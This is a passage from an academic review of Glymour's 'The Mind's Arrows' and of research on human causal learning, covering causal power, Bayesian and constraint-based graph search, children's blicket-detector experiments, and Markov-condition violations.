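Suppose that C can produce E directly with power 0.5. It can also produce D with power 0.8, and D can produce E with power 0.5. The indirect path works with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. C fails to produce E only if both paths fail, so its total power is:

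1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7

The direct power is still 0.5. The question of how strongly C causes E is therefore ambiguous, like the question about camouflage in the tank experiment, and 0.7 and 0.5 can both be correct answers from the same data. If other causes produce E in 20% of cases, E occurs in 76% of all cases with C, and Cheng's formula gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.7. When D is absent, E occurs in 60% of cases with C, and the formula gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.5.

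A second extension concerns causes that are completely determined by other causes. Suppose a virus always causes a fever, nothing else does, and both may cause headaches. The virus and the fever always occur together, so researchers can't tell from patient records how much the fever contributes to the headaches. They could find out by intervening, warming uninfected volunteers until they had a fever. Glymour states the point more broadly than the mathematics requires, because if the virus sometimes fails to cause a fever, comparing infected people with and without a fever is enough to find the fever's power.

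Unobserved preventers are a more serious problem. If C has a power of 0.8 and an unseen factor blocks it completely in half of all cases, C will appear to have a power of 0.4. Neither observing more cases nor intervening on C corrects this estimate, because the blocker still operates. Novick and Cheng accept this limitation, citing Glymour, and restrict their analysis to situations without hidden preventers. However, if the hidden factor blocks only some other cause of E, Cheng's formula still works for C, because the blocked cause can count as part of A.

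A hidden common cause looks just as bad, since it violates the assumption that C and A are independent. But sometimes a learner can still calculate the power. Glymour gives a graph of this kind, which becomes, with invented variables:

free bottle → wine ← stress → headache, and wine → headache

Stress makes people drink and also gives them headaches, but nobody has recorded it. No focal set is available, because wine and stress go together both among people who received a free bottle and among those who did not. Suppose that a shop gives bottles to 1,000 people at random and nothing to another 1,000:

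| | No wine, no headache | Wine, no headache |
|---|---|---|
| No free bottle | 520 | 140 |
| Free bottle | 260 | 270 |

The bottles led 260 people to drink who would otherwise have had neither wine nor a headache. The number who drank without getting a headache rose by only 130, so the wine must have given the other 130 a headache. The wine's power is therefore 130/260, or 0.5. Cheng's formula would give about 0.6 for the people without free bottles, because the drinkers among them were more stressed to begin with.

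Glymour also used the noisy-OR gate to ask how likely a cause is to have been responsible for an effect in a case where both occurred. Courts face this question when someone exposed to a hazard falls ill. In southern Utah, 30 children died of leukaemia in about 691,000 person-years of high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests, compared with 16 in about 590,000 person-years of low exposure. The probability that high exposure alone caused a given death in the first group is ΔP divided by that group's death rate, or about 0.38.

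Power makes less sense for variables such as height, which has no "absent" value. For these, Glymour recommends the average effect of an intervention, which does depend on the setting. In a reply to critics including Christian Luhmann and Woo-kyoung Ahn, Cheng and Novick (2005) acknowledged that their work on causal learning had dealt only with causes and effects that are present or absent. They added that they did not restrict the idea of covariation to such variables.

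### Predictions about people

If people do use noisy-OR graphs, each extension implies something about their judgements. They should give different answers for direct and total power when the question distinguishes the two. They should be unsure how much the fever contributes to the headaches until they can intervene. If they suspect a hidden preventer of one cause, they should become less confident in their estimate for that cause, but not in their estimate for another cause that the preventer does not affect. They should also recognise that anything that causes a preventer will tend to prevent the effect.

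Glymour reported in 1998 that experiments supported Cheng's theory for two candidate causes acting directly on the effect, whether or not an arrow connected the two candidates. He knew of no results for the more complex graphs, and in 2003 he still described the hypotheses that followed from his generalisation as untested.

*Estimating causal strength* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2001) reports three experiments in which people who saw identical data assessed a cause differently depending on the causal role they assigned to a third event, although the effort of processing the data also affected their answers. This supports Glymour's view that people use assumptions about causal structure to decide what to hold fixed. The experiments were not designed to distinguish causal power from ΔP, so they are not evidence for or against causal power.

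### Do people judge by power?

The simplest predictions received much more attention. In an experiment that Buehner and Cheng first reported in 1997, 52 students judged how strongly various rays caused viruses to mutate, and 57 others judged how strongly vaccines prevented disease in rats. Each student saw 15 sets of 16 cases, one case at a time, and rated each candidate from 0 to 100. A selection of the results for the rays:

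| Mutation rate with ray | Without ray | ΔP | Power | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 57.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 88.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 42.6 |

The first two rows support power, since their ratings differ but ΔP is the same. For the vaccines, the base rate had the opposite effect, again as Cheng predicts. With ΔP at −0.25, the mean rating fell from 72 when a quarter of the unvaccinated rats became ill to 21 when all of them did. But the second and third rows support ΔP, because power is 1 in both and the ratings are 31 points apart. The last two rows fit neither measure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) calculated in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that the ratings for the rays correlated overall at 0.889 with ΔP and 0.881 with power.

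Lober and Shanks pressed these objections in 2000. In six experiments, they held either power or ΔP constant and varied the other. Judgements changed even when power stayed the same, and at a constant ΔP they did not always rise with the base rate as power does. Lober and Shanks also defended the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which can produce base-rate effects if people learn at different rates from the outcome's presence and absence. With fixed rates, the effect has the same direction for causes and preventers, but Lober and Shanks suggested that the different stories about rays and vaccines might justify reversing the rates.

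Buehner and colleagues replied that the rating question was ambiguous. "How strongly does this cause the effect?" could mean how much difference the cause makes in the current setting, where ΔP is the right answer, or how much it would make if no other causes were acting, where power is. A cluster analysis of the original data supported them. For the rays, the ratings of one group of 33 students mainly followed power, and those of another group of 19 mainly followed ΔP. For the vaccines, the groups had 23 and 34 students, respectively.

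They then ran a new experiment with a clearer question. Fifty-one students judged whether ten allergy medicines caused or prevented headaches as a side effect. The students learned that the patients were randomly assigned to groups, and saw all 72 patients for each medicine at once, as smiling or frowning faces. If they thought a medicine caused headaches, they estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would get one after taking it. Three medicines had a ΔP of 0.5 but powers of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the median answers were 100, 75 and 50. Two medicines with a power of 0.75 but different ΔPs both had median answers of 75. About a quarter of the students came within ten points of the causal power for every medicine, while nobody followed ΔP throughout. Since both kinds of medicine appeared in one story, Lober and Shanks's explanation could not apply.

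The new question comes close to stating the definition of causal power, so the result may show only that people can work out causal power when asked for it. Buehner and colleagues argue that if people could infer only ΔP, a clearer question should not have changed their responses. That seems right, and it counts against ΔP as a complete account of what people can infer. But it leaves open which quantity people usually have in mind when they call a cause strong.

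Two follow-up experiments in Sheffield presented the patients one at a time. The first, with 31 students, produced noisier data. The median ratings for the three medicines with a ΔP of 0.5 were in the right order, at 80, 60 and 20. When power and ΔP predicted opposite rankings, more students' rankings matched power, but the difference was not significant. Some students thought useless medicines had an effect. In the second follow-up, 9 of 16 students misremembered at least one useless medicine as changing the frequency of headaches. The other seven remembered correctly and rated both useless medicines at zero. Buehner and colleagues concluded that these errors came from misperceiving the data, not from the causal inference, though the sample was small.

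### Whether a cause exists, and how strong it is

Griffiths and Tenenbaum explained the ratings for useless causes differently, proposing that participants were judging how confident they could be that a causal link existed. Their measure, causal support, compares a graph that has an arrow from C to E with one that lacks it. For each graph, they average the probability of the data over all possible strengths, treating every strength as equally likely beforehand. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages.

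Suppose there are eight cases with the candidate and eight without. If the effect never occurs, the data are nine times as probable without the arrow, because any reasonably strong cause should have produced the effect at least once in eight attempts. If the effect always occurs, the data are about 1.4 times as probable with the arrow, which is almost no evidence either way. ΔP is zero in both situations, but confidence in a link should be much lower in the first. People's ratings of the rays followed this pattern: 9.5 when mutations never occurred and 41.1 when they always did. Misperception is therefore not the only possible explanation of such ratings.

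Causal support builds on Cheng's theory, since it uses the noisy-OR gate to calculate the probabilities. But Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, objected that judging structure and judging strength are separate tasks, which people can tell apart. They also cited experiments by their co-author Mimi Liljeholm, in which people's confidence in a link depended more on power and the base rate, and less on the number of cases, than causal support predicts.

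Lu and colleagues kept the noisy-OR gate but replaced the assumption that all strengths are equally likely. In their model, people expect causes to be few and strong, even in an unfamiliar domain. When the data match this expectation, a learner can draw a conclusion from a handful of cases, which would explain why additional cases affect people's judgements less than causal support predicts. The model accounted for judgements of both strength and structure across several data sets. Glymour later criticized this model and others like it.

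Power and simpler measures may also be less opposed than these disputes suggest. Weighted ΔP, which gives the two probabilities in ΔP different weights, was one of the rivals that fitted Buehner and Cheng's original data. In the doctoral thesis *Models of human causal learning*, Beam (2017) argues that weighted ΔP can be used to estimate Cheng's causal power. If so, a good fit for weighted ΔP is not evidence that people are estimating something other than power.

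## How people could learn a causal graph, and what experiments found

Someone who estimates causal power must already know which variable causes which. In *The Mind's Arrows*, Glymour proposes that children work this out using something like the search procedures that computers use to build causal graphs from data. This is the book's boldest claim, and he made it before there was much evidence for it.

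The proposal builds on the "theory theory" of the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, which holds that children learn as scientists do, by forming and revising theories. On a rival view, normal experience only triggers built-in knowledge. In *Android Epistemology for Babies*, Glymour (2000) compares the rival view to a machine that prints E = mc after a hundred data points, E = mc³ after a hundred more, and E = mc² after that. The machine ends with the right equation, but it would print the same one in a world where that equation was false. If the theory theory is right, a child who grew up without gravity would learn a different physics. Glymour thought that raising children without gravity would decide between the two views, and that the experiment was possible but probably impermissible.

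### The frame problem

Gopnik and Meltzoff had not said what procedure the child follows. Any such procedure has to deal with the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first posed as a technical question about describing the effects of actions in logic. Glymour uses the term more loosely, for the problem of picking out the few features of a situation that matter to the outcome of an action, since checking every feature would leave a baby no time to act.

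In his example, when his daughter kicked and cried at night, the lights came on and then a parent arrived. The kicking, the lights and the parent's arrival occurred together, but only the crying made the parent come.

Glymour sketches how a "baby android" might learn a causal graph. It starts with a few features, notes which go together and in what order, and uses the independencies among them to discard associations that are not causal. It needs to consider only a small part of the graph to predict the result of an action. The android assumes that no unnoticed common cause produces the associations. If that is false, it may later find that two associated features are independent once it takes a new feature into account, or it may change one of the two and see that the other stays the same.

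This solves only part of the problem, because the android needs a short list of features before it can draw any graph. Glymour suggests that babies are born with some basic categories. He says he does not know whether babies do what his android does, and has no idea how his daughter combined her causal knowledge into a coherent whole.

### Two ways to find a graph

Suppose a lodger who knows nothing about smoke alarms keeps a nightly record of four things: whether anyone burned toast, whether anyone smoked, whether the alarm sounded and whether the dog barked. In the record, toast and smoking are independent. Each of them is associated with barking, but independent of it given the alarm. There are no other independencies. Constraint-based learning, which builds a graph from such facts, goes as follows:

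1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. The line between toast and smoking goes.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given a neighbour of one of them. The lines from toast and smoking to the dog go, because the alarm makes each pair independent. In larger problems, repeat this step with two neighbours held fixed, then three, and so on.
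4. Find any two variables that share a neighbour but have no line between them. If they were independent without holding that neighbour fixed, it is a collider, so draw both arrows into it: toast → alarm ← smoking.
5. Direct the remaining lines so that they create no new colliders. This gives alarm → dog, because an arrow from the dog to the alarm would make toast and barking independent overall.

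Glymour gave this pattern in *Learning Causes*, using only letters, to show that associations can sometimes establish the direction of causation without information about time. Given the Markov condition and faithfulness, the conclusion holds even if some causes went unrecorded. If burglars set off both the alarm and the dog, and the dog ignored the alarm, toast and barking would be independent, but they are associated in the record. If the dog responded to both burglars and the alarm, toast and barking would be dependent given the alarm, since an alarm without burnt toast would make a burglar more likely. In the record, however, they are independent given the alarm. The lodger still can't tell whether toast sets off the alarm or something unrecorded causes both.

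Other patterns reveal hidden causes. Suppose X is associated only with Y, and W only with Z, while Y and Z are associated with each other. Under the same assumptions, some unrecorded variable must influence both Y and Z.

Bayesian learning compares whole graphs, as in the earlier example of backward blocking. When the learner does not know the strengths, θ, the calculation averages over them for each graph G:

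P(G | data) = ∫ P(G, θ) · P(data | G, θ) dθ / P(data)

The best graph is the one with the highest resulting probability. The two blocks in that example allowed only four graphs, but four variables with no restrictions on the arrows allow 543 graphs without loops, and five allow 29,281.

Glymour reports that computer search programs recovered most of a 37-variable model of an emergency medical system from associations alone. People have less data, memory and time than these programs. In the book he accepts that people are unlikely to integrate probability densities in their heads, and suggests that they use heuristics. His 2003 review mentions two results that make the task look more manageable. Spirtes showed that a constraint-based search can stop at any point and still give correct, though less complete, information. A Bayesian learner can also update after each case and then forget that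 case.

### Using a rule without knowing it

Reviewers were not persuaded. Towl and colleagues wrote that Glymour had developed his psychological model "with minimal attention to evidence concerning human causal inference". A philosopher found the eight-page discussion of learning procedures much too brief. A psychologist objected that if his students' brains already used conditional independence, they should recognise it as easily as a face, yet he had to spend hours teaching them the concept.

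Glymour and his co-authors answered this kind of objection by comparing causal learning to vision. People see depth by using the differences between the images in their two eyes, although few could explain the geometry. In *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004), Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues propose that children likewise learn causes by unconscious procedures. Their theory describes what children work out and leaves open how the brain does it, a level of description that the vision scientist David Marr called computational. They do not claim that children have "little graphs in their heads".

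This answers the question about students well, since a person can follow a rule without being able to state it, as every speaker of a language does. But it means the evidence has to come from how people behave when they learn.

### Children and the blicket detector

Gopnik and colleagues used a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", were on it. An assistant secretly controlled the box. Children aged 3 and 4 did two kinds of task. In each, they watched a sequence and then said whether each block was a blicket:

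| What the children saw | Said A was a blicket | Said B was a blicket |
|---|---|---|
| A works alone, B fails alone, then both together work twice | 96% | 41% |
| A works alone three times; B fails alone once, then works alone twice | 97% | 81.5% |

In both sequences the box lit up every time A was on it and two out of three times B was on it, so the children could not have been relying on those frequencies. In the first sequence B never worked without A. When 30-month-olds had to choose one block, they picked A 78% of the time after the first sequence and 47% after the second.

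The children might only have been associating the word "blicket" with the music. To rule this out, the experimenter put B on the box, where it did nothing, and removed it. She then started the box with A, put B back on the box beside A and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children removed only A 75% of the time, although they had never seen the removal of a block stop the box. When B had also started the box by itself, they removed both blocks at once 50% of the time.

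These experiments show that children make causal inferences and can use them to design a new action, but not that children search for graphs, because the Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce the same judgements if the learning rate is high. The children also showed backward blocking, which the original rule can't explain but revised versions can.

Experiments with puppets were harder to explain by association. Four-year-olds saw two puppets move together and were told that one was making the other move, but not which one. When someone stopped puppet A and puppet B kept moving, most of the children correctly concluded that B was moving A. When stopping either puppet left the other moving, they inferred that something else was moving both. An associative rule can't produce these inferences, because it works only if the possible causes are specified beforehand. But the children saw an intervention,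 which is a much plainer clue than a pattern of independencies. The lodger had to infer the direction of the arrow from alarm to dog without seeing an intervention.

### Adults

In the earliest test, in 1996, Hashem and Cooper gave medical students statistics on two or three variables and asked them what caused what. The students did poorly with three variables, but the samples were so small that a Bayesian program did about as badly in important cases.

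Mark Steyvers and colleagues ran a larger study, *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003). In one experiment, people saw blocks of eight trials and had to say whether A and C both caused B or B caused both A and C. They found out the right answer after each block. About half the participants did no better than chance. Of the rest, some drew sensible Bayesian conclusions but used only the last trial in each block, and others learned from the whole block.

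In another experiment, people chose among 18 possible graphs of three variables. They were good at recognising a common effect but poor at distinguishing chains and common causes that had different middle variables, even though such graphs imply different independencies and so could be told apart. They then chose a variable to intervene on, usually one they thought was the original cause. Seeing the results improved most people's answers, though a few did worse.

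In the Danks–Mackenzie experiment, a minority found the right structure despite a hidden cause. Together with that finding, these results suggest that some adults can learn structure from observation, but they give little support to the idea that everyone has a reliable procedure for doing so.

### Bayesian Ptolemaic psychology

Steyvers and colleagues had modelled their participants as Bayesian learners. Glymour objected to such explanations in *Bayesian Ptolemaic Psychology*, a 2007 essay in a volume honouring the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets by placing circles on circles, but planets do not move that way. Glymour argued that Bayesian models similarly fit people's answers without describing how people reach them, and that simple rules explain Steyvers's results equally well. His targets included an early version of Lu's model, in which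 people expect causes to be few and strong.

A simple rule can match a Bayesian model. Suppose, using invented figures, that A and C agree on 82% of trials when B causes both and on 50% when they are independent causes of B, and that B's own value gives no further clue. A Bayesian who starts with even odds and sees A and C agree on six of eight trials will favour the common cause by about 2.5 to 1. If they agree on only five, the odds are about 1.8 to 1 against it. Someone who just counts agreements, and says "common cause" at six or more, will always give the same answer as the Bayesian.

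Glymour (2011), in *Osiander's psychology*, placed Bayesian psychology in the tradition of Andreas Osiander, who wrote in a preface to Copernicus's book that its astronomical hypotheses need not be true as long as the calculations fitted the observations. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modellers can alter the prior probabilities and other parts of a model in so many ways that no data could refute it.

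The Bayesian modellers replied that critics had mistaken their aim. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) say that a model describes a problem and what a good answer would be. This can help explain why natural selection would favour one mechanism over another, whatever steps the mechanism takes. They say that a match between the model and people's behaviour is not evidence that people are computing the optimal solution, which would be impossible in most realistic problems.

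Glymour had used much the same defence in 2004, when he and Gopnik placed their theory at Marr's computational level. The defence is reasonable for a theory about what people achieve, but it can't support the book's proposal that children search for graphs in something like the way computers do, because that proposal is about the steps children take.

### When people violate the Markov condition

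A theory can predict people's answers without describing the steps they take to reach them. If people reason with causal Bayes nets, their judgements should obey the Markov condition. In experiments that Rehder and Burnett published in 2005, people learned that one cause had several effects, then rated how likely one effect was when they knew whether the cause was present. Under the Markov condition, the presence or absence of the other effects should not have changed these ratings, but it did.

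*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a typical version. Students learn that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Once they know that interest rates are low, learning the level of savings should not change their estimate of the deficit, but they think a small deficit is more likely if savings are high. More than a dozen studies have found violations of this kind. People make a similar mistake with chains, and they treat the independent causes in a collider as if they tended to occur together.

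The violations vary in size. Rehder and Waldmann found mean differences of 0.06 and 0.15 between judgements that should have been equal, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a study by Park and Sloman, some differences were almost zero and others were about 0.2. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, asked whether people would stop making these errors once they had experience of the system. In two studies they published the following year, participants watched cases before judging, and the differences were still 0.19 and 0.13.

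Gopnik and colleagues had expected adults to make mistakes in explicit probability judgements even if their unconscious procedures were sound. That could excuse the violations but would also make the descriptive claim much harder to test in adults.

People may instead be reasoning correctly about a different graph. Mayrhofer and Waldmann, in *Agents and causes*, point out that a graph with hidden variables can satisfy the Markov condition even when the observed variables alone appear to violate it. Suppose people suspect that low interest rates have no effect 20% of the time, and otherwise produce high savings and a small deficit, each with probability 0.9. If savings are high, the rates must be working, so the probability of a small deficit is 0.9. If savings are normal, the rates have probably failed, and that probability drops to 0.26. This explanation resembles Glymour's defence of the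 people who played the tank game. However, Rehder's students also made the error when the cause was absent, and so had no influence that could fail. Explaining that would require another hidden variable.

People may also simplify the problem. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* reports that participants ignored relevant variables, and did better when the experimenters told them whether alternative causes were present. In *Beyond Markov*, people's answers fitted a model in which they favour states where all the variables are present or all are absent. This model fitted better than one in which information leaks past a variable that should block it.

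Zachary Davis and Rehder developed the first of these ideas into a theory called the mutation sampler. In this theory, people answer a question about probabilities by imagining concrete cases. They start with one that obviously fits the causal story, such as low interest rates, a small deficit and high savings, then move from case to case, favouring probable ones. Over thousands of cases, the frequencies would approach the correct probabilities. But people imagine perhaps a dozen, so the starting point has too much influence on their answers.

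For example, suppose there are 100 imagined cases with low interest rates. Both effects, a small deficit and high savings, occur in 49 cases, only the small deficit in 21, only the high savings in 21, and neither in 9. The deficit is small in 70% of cases, whether or not savings are high. Adding 20 copies of the starting case, which has both effects, raises that proportion to 77% among cases with high savings and leaves it at 70% among the rest.

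In Rehder's 2025 test of the mutation sampler, people learned that one variable caused two others, which both influenced a fourth. When every cause made its effect more likely, the usual violations appeared. When one of the two influences on the fourth variable was preventive, the violations disappeared. The mutation sampler predicts this because the first variable then makes the fourth more likely through one path and less likely through the other, so no case is consistent with all the causal links and people have no preferred starting point. The suspicion that the first cause sometimes fails does not explain the result, since its links to its two direct effects were the same in both conditions.

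The theory also partly answers Glymour's complaint about Bayesian models, because it specifies reasoning steps and predicts when they will produce errors. It still derives the probabilities from the causal graph, but people who reason this way follow Glymour's norm only approximately.

### What later researchers took from the book

The book clearly influenced the study of children. Gopnik and Tenenbaum (2007) introduced five papers on cognitive development, three of them on causal learning, and named the book among the works that had inspired this research. They valued causal Bayes nets for making the comparison between children and scientists precise. Gopnik and Schulz (2007) introduced a volume that brought together psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. Their introduction, *Causal Bayes Nets for Dummies, The Psychology of Causal Inference for Nerds*, takes the form of letters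 between two invented students whose advisers were running joint workshops at Stanford.

Glymour had redescribed Cheng's psychological theory as a graph. *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning* cites 2005 work by Danks that extends this approach to a broad range of theories of causal learning, treating them as different ways of estimating strengths in a causal Bayes net. This work does not explain how people find the net's structure.

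Many researchers who adopted the graphs preferred Bayesian learning to constraint-based search. They still have to explain how a child searches so many possible graphs, and some have proposed that children sample a few hypotheses instead of comparing them all. An MIT assignment, *Tenenbaum and friends salute the Reverend Bayes Glymour salutes Kepler*, paired Glymour's Ptolemaic essay, which criticizes the Bayesian approach, with *How to Grow a Mind*, a paper by Tenenbaum, Griffiths and two colleagues.
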